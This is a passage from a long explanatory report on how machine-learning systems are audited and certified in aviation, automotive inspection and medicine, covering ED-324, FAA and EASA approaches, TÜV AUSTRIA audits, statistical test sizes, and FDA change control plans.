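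The standard was still unpublished in early December 2026. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026 and was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information, the worked use cases and a report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027. Until then, applicants have to interpret the standard without its official examples.

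The committee applies the standard to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models plus the data processing they need. For the runway camera, this includes the program that crops and rescales each picture. The definition prevents a team from verifying the network but overlooking that program.

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. ED-324 joins two Vs into a W. In the first, developers set requirements for the constituent, prepare the data, then train and verify the model. In the second, they build and verify the version for the aircraft under existing software and hardware standards.

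A document called the model description connects a model's training to its implementation. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), it must record every operation in the network and how data flow between them, and leave out anything that matters only for training, such as the learning rate. A programmer who has never seen the training software should be able to rebuild the model from it.

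### Why the copy must behave like the original

The same formula can give different results on a computer depending on the order of the calculations, because the computer rounds after each step. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 + 4 first and then 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a network performs millions of additions, and the aircraft's computer may do them in a different order from the data centre's computer.

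Valot and colleagues, who work for Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, therefore distinguish four levels of detail for a model description. The lowest gives only the mathematics. The next adds how the computer stores numbers, the third fixes the order of all operations, and the highest assigns each operation to particular hardware. At the highest level, the two versions should agree to the last bit. More detail leaves less room for differences but takes more work.

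Exact agreement is often unnecessary. Let *y* be the correct answer for a picture, *a* the trained model's answer and *b* the answer of the version in the aircraft. Then

|*b* − *y*| ≤ |*a* − *y*| + |*b* − *a*|.

Suppose the camera has to estimate the distance to the runway's centreline to within 2.0 metres, and the trained model's largest error on the test pictures is 1.6 metres. The estimates from the version in the aircraft can differ from the trained model's by up to 0.4 metres. If engineers compress the network and the largest difference is 0.3 metres, the requirement still holds on those pictures. If the largest difference is 0.5 metres, the compressed network may still meet the requirement because the two errors may partly cancel, but the engineers would have to check its estimates against the correct distances.

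If no score in a network that sorts pictures into classes changes by more than ε, a picture can change class only if its two highest scores differ by 2ε or less. If 40 of 10,000 correctly classified pictures meet that condition, accuracy can fall by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Valot and colleagues extend the method to other measures, but their formula for the mean squared error can underestimate the increase. It allows for a rise of ε² + 2ε|bias|, where the bias is the model's average signed error. Suppose the model is off by +1 metre on one picture and −1 metre on another, so its bias is zero, and the version in the aircraft pushes both answers another 0.1 metres away from the truth. The mean squared error rises from 1.00 to 1.21, but the formula allows for a rise of only 0.01. Replacing |bias| with the average size of the errors makes the formula safe in every case. Here that average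 is 1 metre, so the formula allows for a rise of 0.21.

In tests on industrial examples, the converted models could satisfy the same properties as the originals, even when they used less precise numbers or ran on embedded computers. This is encouraging for the second V, which looks more tractable than the first. Engineers can run the original and converted models side by side and compare them, whereas in the first V they have to establish whether the model is right about the world. A comparison on test pictures covers only those pictures, so limits that hold for every permitted input would require formal verification.

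### The American approach and a trial application

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects instead of general guidance. An applicant proposes a learned function under the existing rules, and where those rules don't fit, the applicant and the FAA agree on a method and record it in an "issue paper". The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and the agency plans to approve only learned AI at first. It also cautions against describing AI as if it were a person, because the designers have to remain accountable.

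Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a real trial in which Collins Aerospace built a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. The company deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm, at development assurance level D. It gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, its data and its training, along with test results on accuracy and reliability. The company and the FAA then agreed in issue paper SP06883WI-Q on how this evidence could satisfy the rules. The issue paper applies to several equipment standards.

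The trial shows that a learned component can fit into the existing American process. It is a weak guide to harder cases, partly because Bezzecchi and colleagues give no accuracy figures or amounts of data, and one of them works for Collins. The task was also unusually convenient because the network replaced an algorithm. Engineers could in principle calculate the right answer for as many test cases as they liked, whereas no algorithm supplies the right answer for every picture of a runway.

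The FAA takes part in the work on ED-324 but worries that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model instead of how well the finished one works. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of each model and to show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
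- how large an error to expect in use
- how much statistical confidence the results deserve
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

The same disagreement arises over Automotive SPICE, because a supplier can have excellent processes and still produce a poor detector. The FAA is right that records of careful training cannot establish how often the runway camera fails. But measurements alone are not enough either, because only the records of the engineers' work can show whether they tuned the network on the test pictures. The committee describes its approach as "performance-based", with thresholds for acceptable error, so the disagreement may be smaller than it sounds.

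Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common process, manufacturers would have to certify each system twice, at a cost that would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. Their employers would bear that cost, so they have an interest in the argument. They recommend joint trial projects and want the FAA and EASA to accept each other's findings. In June 2026 the two agencies announced regular leadership reviews of certification and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

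### A certification score from 0 to 100

Neither regulator combines its evidence into a single score. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for systems at development assurance level D. Automated checks and human reviewers score 14 activities from 0 to 100. Weighted averages of these scores give a score for each of four processes, and a weighted average of the process scores gives the total. A total of at least 90 is rated "optimal assurance", at least 80 "strong", at least 70 "moderate", at least 60 "limited", and below 60 "insufficient".

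The researchers, from a university in Hyderabad, tried this on Air Sight, a detector that helps pilots of surveillance aircraft distinguish military from civilian vehicles below.

| Process | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 | 23.5 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 | 31.5 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 | 9.2 |
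| Total | | 1.00 | 74.7 |

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that Air Sight has "moderate assurance" and meets the criteria for level D. The weights are supposed to depend on the system's criticality, its AI level, the complexity of its model and the context, but the paper has no formula for deriving them. Other weights give other verdicts on the same evidence:

| Rule | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
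| Published weights | 74.7 | Moderate |
| Equal weights | 70.5 | Moderate |
| Weights of verification and quality assurance swapped | 69.0 | Limited |
| Lowest process score | 52.5 | Insufficient |

The weights inside the processes cause a more serious problem. Model performance makes up 25 per cent of verification and validation, which makes up 35 per cent of the total, so it counts for only 8.75 per cent overall. Model documentation counts for more, at 10.5 per cent. A detector with zero for model performance and full marks for everything else would score 91.25, which earns the highest verdict, "optimal assurance".

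A minimum score for each activity would prevent this, much as NASA rates a system by its least ready part. If the minimum were 60, for example, Air Sight would fail on quality assurance, where reviewers found that operators struggled to interpret its decisions in fast-changing scenes. The 14 individual scores help reveal such weaknesses, which the total mostly hides.

The scores are also easy to misread. Air Sight scored 95 for model performance, but when the researchers added random noise to the pictures, it found 75 per cent of the vehicles, and 79 per cent of its detections were correct. They considered the decline minimal. Level D reflects only what a failure would do to the aircraft, so it doesn't account for the possible danger to people in a civilian lorry that Air Sight mistakes for a military one.

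### The rules in late 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into rules because the EU's AI Act requires aviation law to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, and a second notice is to apply them to particular areas such as aircraft and air traffic control. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the planned date for the second notice, which had not yet appeared in September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

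| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published March 2024; guidance, not binding | AI levels 1 and 2; machine learning |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had yet to publish its responses in September | AI levels 1 and 2; learning with or without labelled examples |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Adds AI level 3, reinforcement learning and AI that reasons from stored knowledge |
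| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 | Learning from labelled examples, up to development assurance level C |

The documents differ in scope. A maker whose model learns without labelled examples would fall under the proposed rules but could not use ED-324 to show that it complies. The delay to ED-324 could leave other makers in the same position if the rules take effect first. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern about the standard was whether it would be ready in time to support the rules.

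EASA (2026) calls Proposed Issue 03 the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft includes a "net safety benefit" provision. Certification has traditionally assessed the consequences of a system's failure without giving credit for the accidents it prevents. Under the draft, a special EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one step for an AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

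Suppose pilots make 20 dangerous approaches per million without the runway camera and 8 with it, and the camera causes 2 of those 8. The other 6 would have happened anyway, so the camera prevents 14. Traditional certification covers only the 2 it causes, so it could keep a life-saving product out of the cockpit. But a lower assurance level means less checking of the camera, so the true number it causes might be 5 or 15 without anyone knowing. EASA could reduce this risk by granting the credit only after a long trial in which the camera runs on real flights without influencing them, and by withdrawing the credit if the failure rate in service is higher than the trial suggested.

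## How test agencies audit and certify AI products

An aircraft maker must satisfy a regulator, but the maker of a factory camera may instead pay a test agency to examine and certify its product. TÜV AUSTRIA, an Austrian inspection company, began developing an audit catalogue for such examinations in 2019 with machine-learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. The Certification Readiness Matrix scores the quality of audit methods, whereas TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors use such methods to decide whether a particular product passes.

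### What the auditors examine

*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first edition of the catalogue, with about 200 requirements. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the second edition, whose three parts cover secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional requirements are the core, and their 13 sections run from defining the task to documenting the finished product.

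The developers first compare their own work with the requirements. The auditors then agree on the scope with them, read the documents, interview the people responsible, and inspect test reports and measurements. A certificate lasts three years, with a monitoring audit every year and after major changes. The certificate applies to one fixed version of the model, so a retrained detector needs a follow-up audit.

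Winter and colleagues sort products into four criticality levels. At level 2, a failure could cause limited, temporary harm; at level 3 it could kill someone, and at level 4 it could kill many people. The 2021 catalogue covered only levels 1 and 2, so an automatic braking system was out of scope. TÜV AUSTRIA now advertises the framework for safety-critical applications in *Trusted AI*, although Schweighofer and colleagues still list tailored assessments for healthcare and autonomous driving as future research. They also state that the scheme is not accredited and does not replace the notified-body assessment that the AI Act requires for some products.

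### Functional trustworthiness

The catalogue's central idea comes from a 2023 position paper on the draft AI Act by Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. They argued that nobody can predict from the training process how a large network will behave, so somebody has to measure it, as medical researchers measure the effect of a drug. A valid measurement needs a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements that follow from the risks, and a statistical test on independently drawn examples.

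The domain definition has to let an outsider repeat the test. For the pedestrian detector, it would describe the intended use (braking on dry urban roads in daylight at up to 50 km/h) and the technical limits on the input, such as the camera's resolution and mounting height. It would also include a procedure for drawing examples. The start-up might pick journeys at random from a fleet's records and take the first pedestrian encounter on each.

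The way a test sample is chosen can change an AI system's score even when the system stays the same. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that checks painted metal parts for scratches in a factory where 80 per cent of the parts are blue and 20 per cent are red. If the system judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly, it would score 80 per cent on a random sample but 50 per cent on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. A buyer who sees only "80 per cent accurate" cannot tell whether the system works on red parts.

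A risk analysis should determine the minimum performance. Engineers usually estimate the likelihood of a failure, but Nessler and colleagues want developers of learned components to set a target likelihood and test against it. Suppose people step in front of a carmaker's fleet 10,000 times a year, and the carmaker decides it can justify at most one failure a year to brake in time. The requirement is then a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 encounters.

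Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw the test examples after training has finished. They reject a fixed official test set because information about it would eventually leak into training. An agency therefore can't, for example, test pedestrian detectors on the same examples for ten years.

They also reject rules about training data. Nobody can control how much each example influences the result, they argue, so a balanced training set does not guarantee a fair or accurate model, and only tests of the finished model count. EASA, by contrast, also sets requirements for the data. In the more moderate 2025 catalogue, Schweighofer and colleagues call it an illusion that performance tests alone are sufficient, and their auditors also examine how the team collected its data and built the model. That seems right because, as in aviation, only the development records can show whether test data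 leaked into training.

### What went wrong in real audits

TÜV AUSTRIA has audited several AI systems already in use. Schweighofer and colleagues list typical faults from these audits. Some of them appear below, with invented equivalents for the pedestrian detector.

| Part of the audit | Fault the auditors found | Equivalent in the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Simple rules written by an expert could have done the job | A learned component decides when the car is stationary |
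| Application domain | All data came from German-speaking countries, but the product was for all of Europe | The maker tests in Munich and sells in Naples |
| Data collection | The team imitated some operating conditions with image filters | Digital rain replaces real rain |
| Pre-processing | Pictures from one video were in both the training and the test data | The test shows the same pedestrian half a second later |
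| Inspection of single cases | The team ignored a systematic weakness because the overall score looked good | The detector misses wheelchair users but finds 99.5 per cent of people |
| Explainability | The team trusted the model too much because an explanation method highlighted the middle of the object | A heat map on the pedestrian's chest reassures everyone |
| Failure handling | The system kept no record of when its fallback took over | Nobody knows how often the detector switched itself off |

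The video fault is a case of data leakage, in which a model gets information during training that it should not have. In a well-known example, developers training a model to detect pneumonia split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at random, so many patients were in both the training and the validation data. The model could score well by recognising patients. When the developers later kept each patient's X-rays together, performance fell. Winter and colleagues describe a contest to identify marine animals from sound recordings, in which one team reached almost 100 per cent using only the length, time stamp and order of the files.

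These faults are serious and easy for a maker to overlook, which is a good argument for an outside audit. But Schweighofer and colleagues do not report the number of audits or how often each fault occurred, and several of them work for the company that sells the certificate. Their list shows that auditors can find important faults, but showing that certified products fail less often would require following certified and uncertified products in use.

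### How many tests are enough?

A good score on a small sample may be luck. Schweighofer and colleagues consider a system that must be more than 90 per cent accurate. If it gets 94 of 100 examples right, it fails the statistical test, because a system that was only 90 per cent accurate would do at least that well 11.7 per cent of the time, and the accepted limit is 5 per cent. If it gets 188 of 200 right, its observed accuracy is still 94 per cent, but it passes because that probability drops to 3.2 per cent.

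Very low failure rates need far more tests, as the 3/*n* rule mentioned earlier implies. To derive the rule, let *p* be the true rate at which the car fails to brake in time. The chance of *n* independent encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

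(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the start-up needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure, or more if it wants to allow for some failures.

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
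| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

The start-up has to choose a row before it begins testing. If it plans 30,000 encounters, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47,000, it gives itself a second chance to pass. A detector with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

The shortest test also often rejects good products. A detector that fails once in 20,000 encounters has half the allowed failure rate, but its chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure is 22 per cent. A detector would have to fail about once in 285,000 encounters to have a 90 per cent chance of passing. Allowing three failures in 78,000 encounters raises the first detector's chance to 46 per cent, so a maker confident in its product may prefer the longer test.

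Small groups need separate tests, as do the rare landings on wet runways at dusk. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, 30,000 random encounters would include only about 150 with wheelchair users. The start-up would need another 30,000 encounters with wheelchair users to make the same claim for them as for everyone else.

### How the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes independent encounters, so, as noted earlier, several pictures of one encounter do not count as separate tests. If the start-up reports 30,000 pictures without a miss, but they come from 1,000 encounters with thirty pictures each, the bound can be as weak as 3 in 1,000, thirty times weaker than the start-up thinks. In less extreme cases, statisticians often estimate the effective number of tests as

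*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *m* is the number of pictures per encounter and *r* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 30 and *r* = 0.5, the 30,000 pictures are worth about 1,900 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1 in 650. This is only an approximation for rare failures, but it shows how quickly the evidence shrinks. Encounters on the same street on the same sunny afternoon are not fully independent either.

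The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same. Schweighofer and colleagues give a limit on how much the error rate can change if conditions change. As long as the correct answers to given inputs stay the same, the error rate can change by at most the "total variation distance" between the old and new domains. This distance is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of situations differs between the two domains.

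Suppose the start-up proves a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 on dry roads, and the carmaker then sells the car in a region where 2 per cent of encounters happen in snow. The distance is 0.02, so the failure rate could rise to about 2 per cent, 200 times the proven limit, if the detector failed every time in snow. If it failed one time in ten in snow, the overall rate could still be about 21 times the limit. Even 30,000 dry-road tests without a failure therefore offer little protection against a small share of situations that the test left out.

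After certification, Schweighofer and colleagues want the maker to monitor the system's performance. Checking whether the detector was right requires somebody to label new pictures, which is slow and expensive, so the maker may have to monitor the inputs for changes instead. Some changes are harmless, for example if more people start wearing blue coats and the detector handles blue coats well. When monitoring flags a change, the maker should therefore test the detector on a fresh labelled sample before deciding whether to retrain it.

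Retraining creates another statistical problem, because every test is a new chance to pass by luck. If ten successive versions all have a failure rate right at the limit and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40 per cent. One remedy is to reduce each version's chance to 0.5 per cent, but each would then need about 53,000 encounters without a failure to pass.

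Schweighofer and colleagues propose "fixed sequence testing", which tests every version at the full 5 per cent level but allows no later version to pass once one has failed. An alternative, the "fallback procedure", divides the 5 per cent among the versions in advance. If a version passes, its share is added to the next version's; if it fails, its share is lost. The start-up could continue after a failure, but with a stricter test. Unlike simple retesting, both methods keep the chance of ever certifying an unfit version at or below 5 per cent.

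Random tests reveal little about deliberate attacks, so TÜV AUSTRIA also requires separate tests with current attack methods and an assessment of any defence the maker has added.

### Testing a less dangerous machine

Some tests are too dangerous to run, or need conditions that nobody can arrange. *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024), published by the US standards agency NIST, suggests testing a less dangerous machine that resembles the critical one. Its example is a series of four machines with similar software for navigation and avoiding obstacles: a robot vacuum cleaner, a robot that sprays weeds, a robot lawnmower and a driverless car.

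Testers first decide how critical the real system is, then look for proxies that match it in physical environment, purpose, operation, algorithms and development techniques. Next, they run both through ordinary situations to see whether they behave alike. Finally, they write "misuse cases", such as a broken camera that makes a weed-spraying robot spray a person, and test these on the proxies.

A failure on the proxy can be very useful. If the vacuum cleaner drives into glass doors because of a flaw in the obstacle software, the car's engineers know what to look for. It is much harder to conclude anything from a success, because testers can compare the two machines only in situations that are safe for both. They then have to assume that the similarity extends to dangerous situations, where they cannot check it.

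Laplante and colleagues accept that a proxy will probably not cover everything and that equivalent training data may be impossible to get. They set no threshold for how similar the machines must be and report no trial. Their worked example also suggests that the comparison is too coarse. The vacuum cleaner and the weed robot have identical entries in every category, even though only the weed robot carries poison. Both get the highest score for risk to humans, as does the car.

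For the pedestrian detector, a closer proxy would be testing the actual car on a track with a soft dummy. This test replaces the pedestrian and the street but keeps the camera, the network and the brakes. Even then, 30,000 successful stops would prove a failure rate only for dummies on that track.

### A Swiss catalogue of methods

Auditors have to decide which tests to run, as well as how many. Swiss researchers and the certification company CertX worked on this in the CertAInty project. Forster, Schilling and colleagues report in *AI Assessment in Practice* that the team drew on 38 standards, laws and guidelines to write a list of objectives. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which can be a process, a document or a technical test. For example, one objective is to define performance metrics, and the applicant can meet it partly by justifying the choice of metrics.

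The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Of the objectives, 62 cover human oversight, 36 cover reliability and only two cover safety. Many of the reliability objectives also matter for safety, but an assessor of a braking system would still need a safety standard as well.

The team also collected 95 technical methods for assessing AI models and selected 50 for trials, using criteria that included relevance, running time and computing requirements. These criteria are practical, but a method that runs quickly with little computing power is not necessarily a good one, so an auditor should know whether the team dropped a method because it was weak or because it was slow.

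Forster and colleagues keep the objectives in the project management program Jira and link them to software that tests a model automatically whenever its code or data change. Either the developers or the certifier can run this software. Automatic testing makes it easy to catch a detector that has got worse after retraining. But repeated runs can leak information about the test into the model, a problem that Automotive SPICE assessors also look for, so the certifier should use new examples for the final decision.

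The researchers tried the workflow on a program that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. *certAInty*, a project poster by Denzel, Forster and colleagues, adds autonomous driving as a third case. The trials show that the tools can run on different kinds of images. Neither publication gives the test results or the faults found, so they do not show whether the scheme can distinguish safe products from unsafe ones.

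### Grading process and outcome separately

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes separate grades for how a team worked and what it produced, because the quality of a product doesn't always reflect the care that went into it. Assessors interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects, and collect data, code and documents. They then grade process and outcome as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading" on many points across the system's life cycle. The weakest stage sets the overall rating.

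A start-up that asked drivers and road safety experts what its detector should do would earn a high grade for process. If the finished detector still made cars brake for shadows so often that drivers switched it off, it would earn a low grade for outcome. A single middling grade would hide both results. The Swiss scheme and the American prototype therefore suit different purposes.

| | CertAInty | Third-party assurance prototype |
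|---|---|---|
| What assessors use | Objectives, means of compliance and technical tests | Interviews, documents and a table of maturity levels |
| Result | A certificate if the product complies | Separate grades, an overall rating and recommendations |
| Trials | Skin lesions, construction vehicles, autonomous driving | Document tagging, allocation of housing assistance |
| What the trials produced | A working test process, with no published test results | Problems with planning and consultation, but no data on outcomes |

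Kim and colleagues tried their prototype on two systems. The first had tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. The researchers interviewed four employees there. One described the system as "building something that no one was asking for", and another said the business had wanted to show that it was doing something with AI. The second system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. In seven interviews there, the researchers learned that a user could not find out how the system affected people in need.

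An accuracy test would have missed these useful findings. But neither system was safety-critical, and the researchers did not collect the data, performance figures or documentation needed to grade outcomes. That gap arguably warrants the lowest rating on their own scale, "inadequate access". The trials therefore support the interview method but did not test half of the grading scheme.

Six experts also commented on the framework after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it comprehensive, but one, a lawyer at a car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The accounting firm PwC, a likely seller of such assurance, sponsored the research centre that funded the work.

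### Would two auditors reach the same grade?

Two auditors who apply the same statistical test to the same results will reach the same verdict, but if each draws a new sample, they may disagree by chance even though neither has made a mistake. Suppose a detector fails once in 100,000 encounters, a tenth of the permitted rate, and each auditor allows no failures in 30,000 encounters. The detector has a 74 per cent chance of passing each audit, so the auditors have a 38 per cent chance of disagreeing. Longer tests that allow a few failures would make such disagreements rarer for a detector this good.

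Auditors may also understand the domain differently. Two reasonable auditors may disagree on whether a road with a few damp patches is dry, and they will then collect different pictures. Schweighofer and colleagues admit that no written definition can be fully precise, and borrow the idea of an "average informed user" from product liability law.

Maturity grades leave even more to judgement. In the American prototype, one description of a "basic" process includes "there is room for improvement", while the "intermediate" version has "there is some room for improvement". The descriptions also differ in how much approval the team has obtained, but an assessor with a borderline case could easily choose either. Three of the six experts thought that inconsistent judgements or differences in skill could lead to errors, and one warned that the errors could be "quite severe".

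There is little direct evidence on whether assessors agree on grades. Two of the researchers separately analysed three interview transcripts and largely agreed on the themes, but they were not comparing grades. At TÜV AUSTRIA, the auditors' instructions are confidential, and Winter and colleagues acknowledge that certification depends heavily on trust in the auditors' competence and experience. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that outside auditors cannot use the catalogue to certify a model, because it is not public. This also prevents them from checking whether they would reach the same verdict.

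An agency could measure how often its auditors agree by sending two teams to the same company and keeping them apart until both had finished. It would have to allow for agreement by chance. If each team passes 90 per cent of the requirements, two teams choosing at random would still agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Real teams that agree on 88 per cent are therefore only a third of the way from chance to full agreement, (88 − 82) / (100 − 82). The agency should also report agreement on critical requirements separately, since a dispute over whether test pictures leaked into the training data matters far more than one over the format of a user manual.

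## Medicine: makers, hospitals and regulators

Drug companies had to validate their computer systems long before they used AI, because a software fault on a production line can spoil a whole batch of medicine. *AI Maturity Model for GxP Application* (Erdmann, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022), from a working group of the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, proposes a way to extend this practice to machine-learning components. It presents a matrix for systems that fall under "GxP", the industry's name for its good-practice rules. At the time, no regulator had specific guidance on validating AI in such systems.

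### A maturity grade for what a system may do

Erdmann and colleagues define maturity as how far a system can take control and develop by its own mechanisms, within limits that its users and regulators set. They grade control and autonomy separately.

| Stage | Control over the process | Autonomy in updating itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such stage) | Follows fixed rules without machine learning |
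| 1 | Runs alongside the normal process and at most gives advice | Stays the same until people decide to retrain it |
| 2 | Produces results that an operator must approve | Signals that it may need retraining, which people then do |
| 3 | Runs the process, but an operator can interrupt or overrule it | Retrains automatically, with a manual check, for example of the training data |
| 4 | Monitors itself and stops when inputs leave the known range | Learns by itself towards a measurable goal |
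| 5 | Also corrects itself | Learns by itself without a clear measure of success |

Each combination of control and autonomy stages belongs to one of six validation levels, which set the minimum amount of checking. Suppose two factories use cameras to find glass particles in vials of an injected drug. In the first, an operator approves every result and engineers retrain the model once a year. This system is at control stage 2 and autonomy stage 1, which puts it at validation level III. In the second, the system sorts vials by itself and stops if the pictures look unlike earlier ones. It also retrains automatically, although an engineer checks the new training data. This system is at control stage 4 and autonomy stage 3, which puts it at level V.

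| Introduced at level | Minimum activities | First camera | Second camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Validate the computer system as usual | Yes | Yes |
| III | Justify the choice of model; verify the training data; check the trained model; monitor inputs in use; define how to retrain | Yes | Yes |
| IV | Monitor the model's quality in use; track quality indicators and report problems; validate how people overrule and accept the system | No | Yes |
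| V | Retest periodically on a defined test set; show that the self-monitoring works; check a sample of results | No | Yes |

The first factory has six kinds of work to do and the second has twelve. A high grade here is a reason for more checking, not an achievement as it is in the Capability Maturity Model. Like EASA's AI levels, the grade describes how much the system does without people, so a badly tested camera could have a higher grade than a well-tested one. Erdmann and colleagues accept that a company may sensibly move a system to a lower grade if new risks emerge. They had no validation method to offer for level VI, where systems learn autonomously, and knew of no system in drug production at control stage 4 or 5.

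A company can remove an important check without changing a system's level. In an example by Erdmann and colleagues, a system with a model that people retrain stays at level III when the company stops checking every result. Suppose the first camera misses 5 defective vials a day and the operator catches 4 of them. If the factory removes the operator, it releases 5 defective vials a day instead of 1, but the minimum validation stays the same. Erdmann and colleagues say the company may add sample checks, depending on how critical the process is, but the matrix does not require them until level V.

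The two scales also don't measure harm. A camera that inspects vitamin tablets can fall in the same cell as one that inspects a cancer drug, so the company needs a separate risk assessment. Harm matters even at level I, which requires no validation because the system only runs in parallel and has no formal influence on the product. Erdmann and colleagues warn that operators who see its advice for long enough may start using it to justify their decisions, which would let an unvalidated system affect the medicine.

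### American change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same question about updates to medical devices, which include diagnostic software. The maker designs and runs the tests and submits the evidence, and the FDA reviews it. In the EU, notified bodies review many devices instead. Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

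A maker normally has to resubmit a device to FDA after a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For a model that improves with every new batch of data, this could mean a new submission for every retraining. In December 2022 Congress gave FDA explicit powers to approve a series of changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

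Imagine software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and moves suspicious pictures to the top of the radiologist's list. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the maker writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which changes it intends to make | Retrain twice a year to cover new portable X-ray machines |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, verify and validate each change, with pass marks set in advance | The new version must find at least 95 per cent of collapsed lungs in the test pictures |
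| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will limit the risks | Retraining could make results worse on older machines, so test these separately |

The agency reviews the plan together with the device. If a retrained version then passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it without asking again. If the maker also wants the software to detect pneumonia, it must make a new submission, because the plan does not cover that intended use.

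FDA wants test data to be independent of the training data, generally from several sites that supplied no training data. It also avoids using "validation" to mean tuning a model, which prevents the ambiguity found in Automotive SPICE. Plans can cover updates that the software makes automatically, which EASA rules out for aircraft in operation. FDA particularly encourages makers of high-risk devices to discuss a plan with the agency before submitting it.

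Under such a plan, the agency approves the method of checking and the maker applies it, so each update is a first-party assessment. Much depends on how that method defines a pass. If a device may lose up to one percentage point in the share of collapsed lungs it detects with each update, one that started at 96 per cent could be at 91 per cent after five updates without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum would prevent this, as would comparing every version with the one the agency originally reviewed.

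The law also requires a maker claiming equivalence to a device with a change control plan to use the version from before any planned changes. Otherwise, competitors' products could be compared with a device that had gradually changed under its own plan. The agency may also require a maker to notify it if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

### Separate duties for makers and hospitals in England

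A change control plan is an agreement between maker and regulator. England's clinical safety standards add duties for the organisation that uses the product. DCB0129 applies to makers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the hospitals, surgeries and care providers that deploy them. The explanations that Gigiu proposes as safety evidence would go in the documents for these standards.

According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the maker must manage clinical risks in proportion to their size, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The hospital must then assess and manage the risks of using the system on its own wards. The NHS's AI and Digital Regulations Service tells hospitals they may ask for the maker's safety case report, which lists the risks the maker found, the controls it built in, and any controls it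 has transferred to the hospital.

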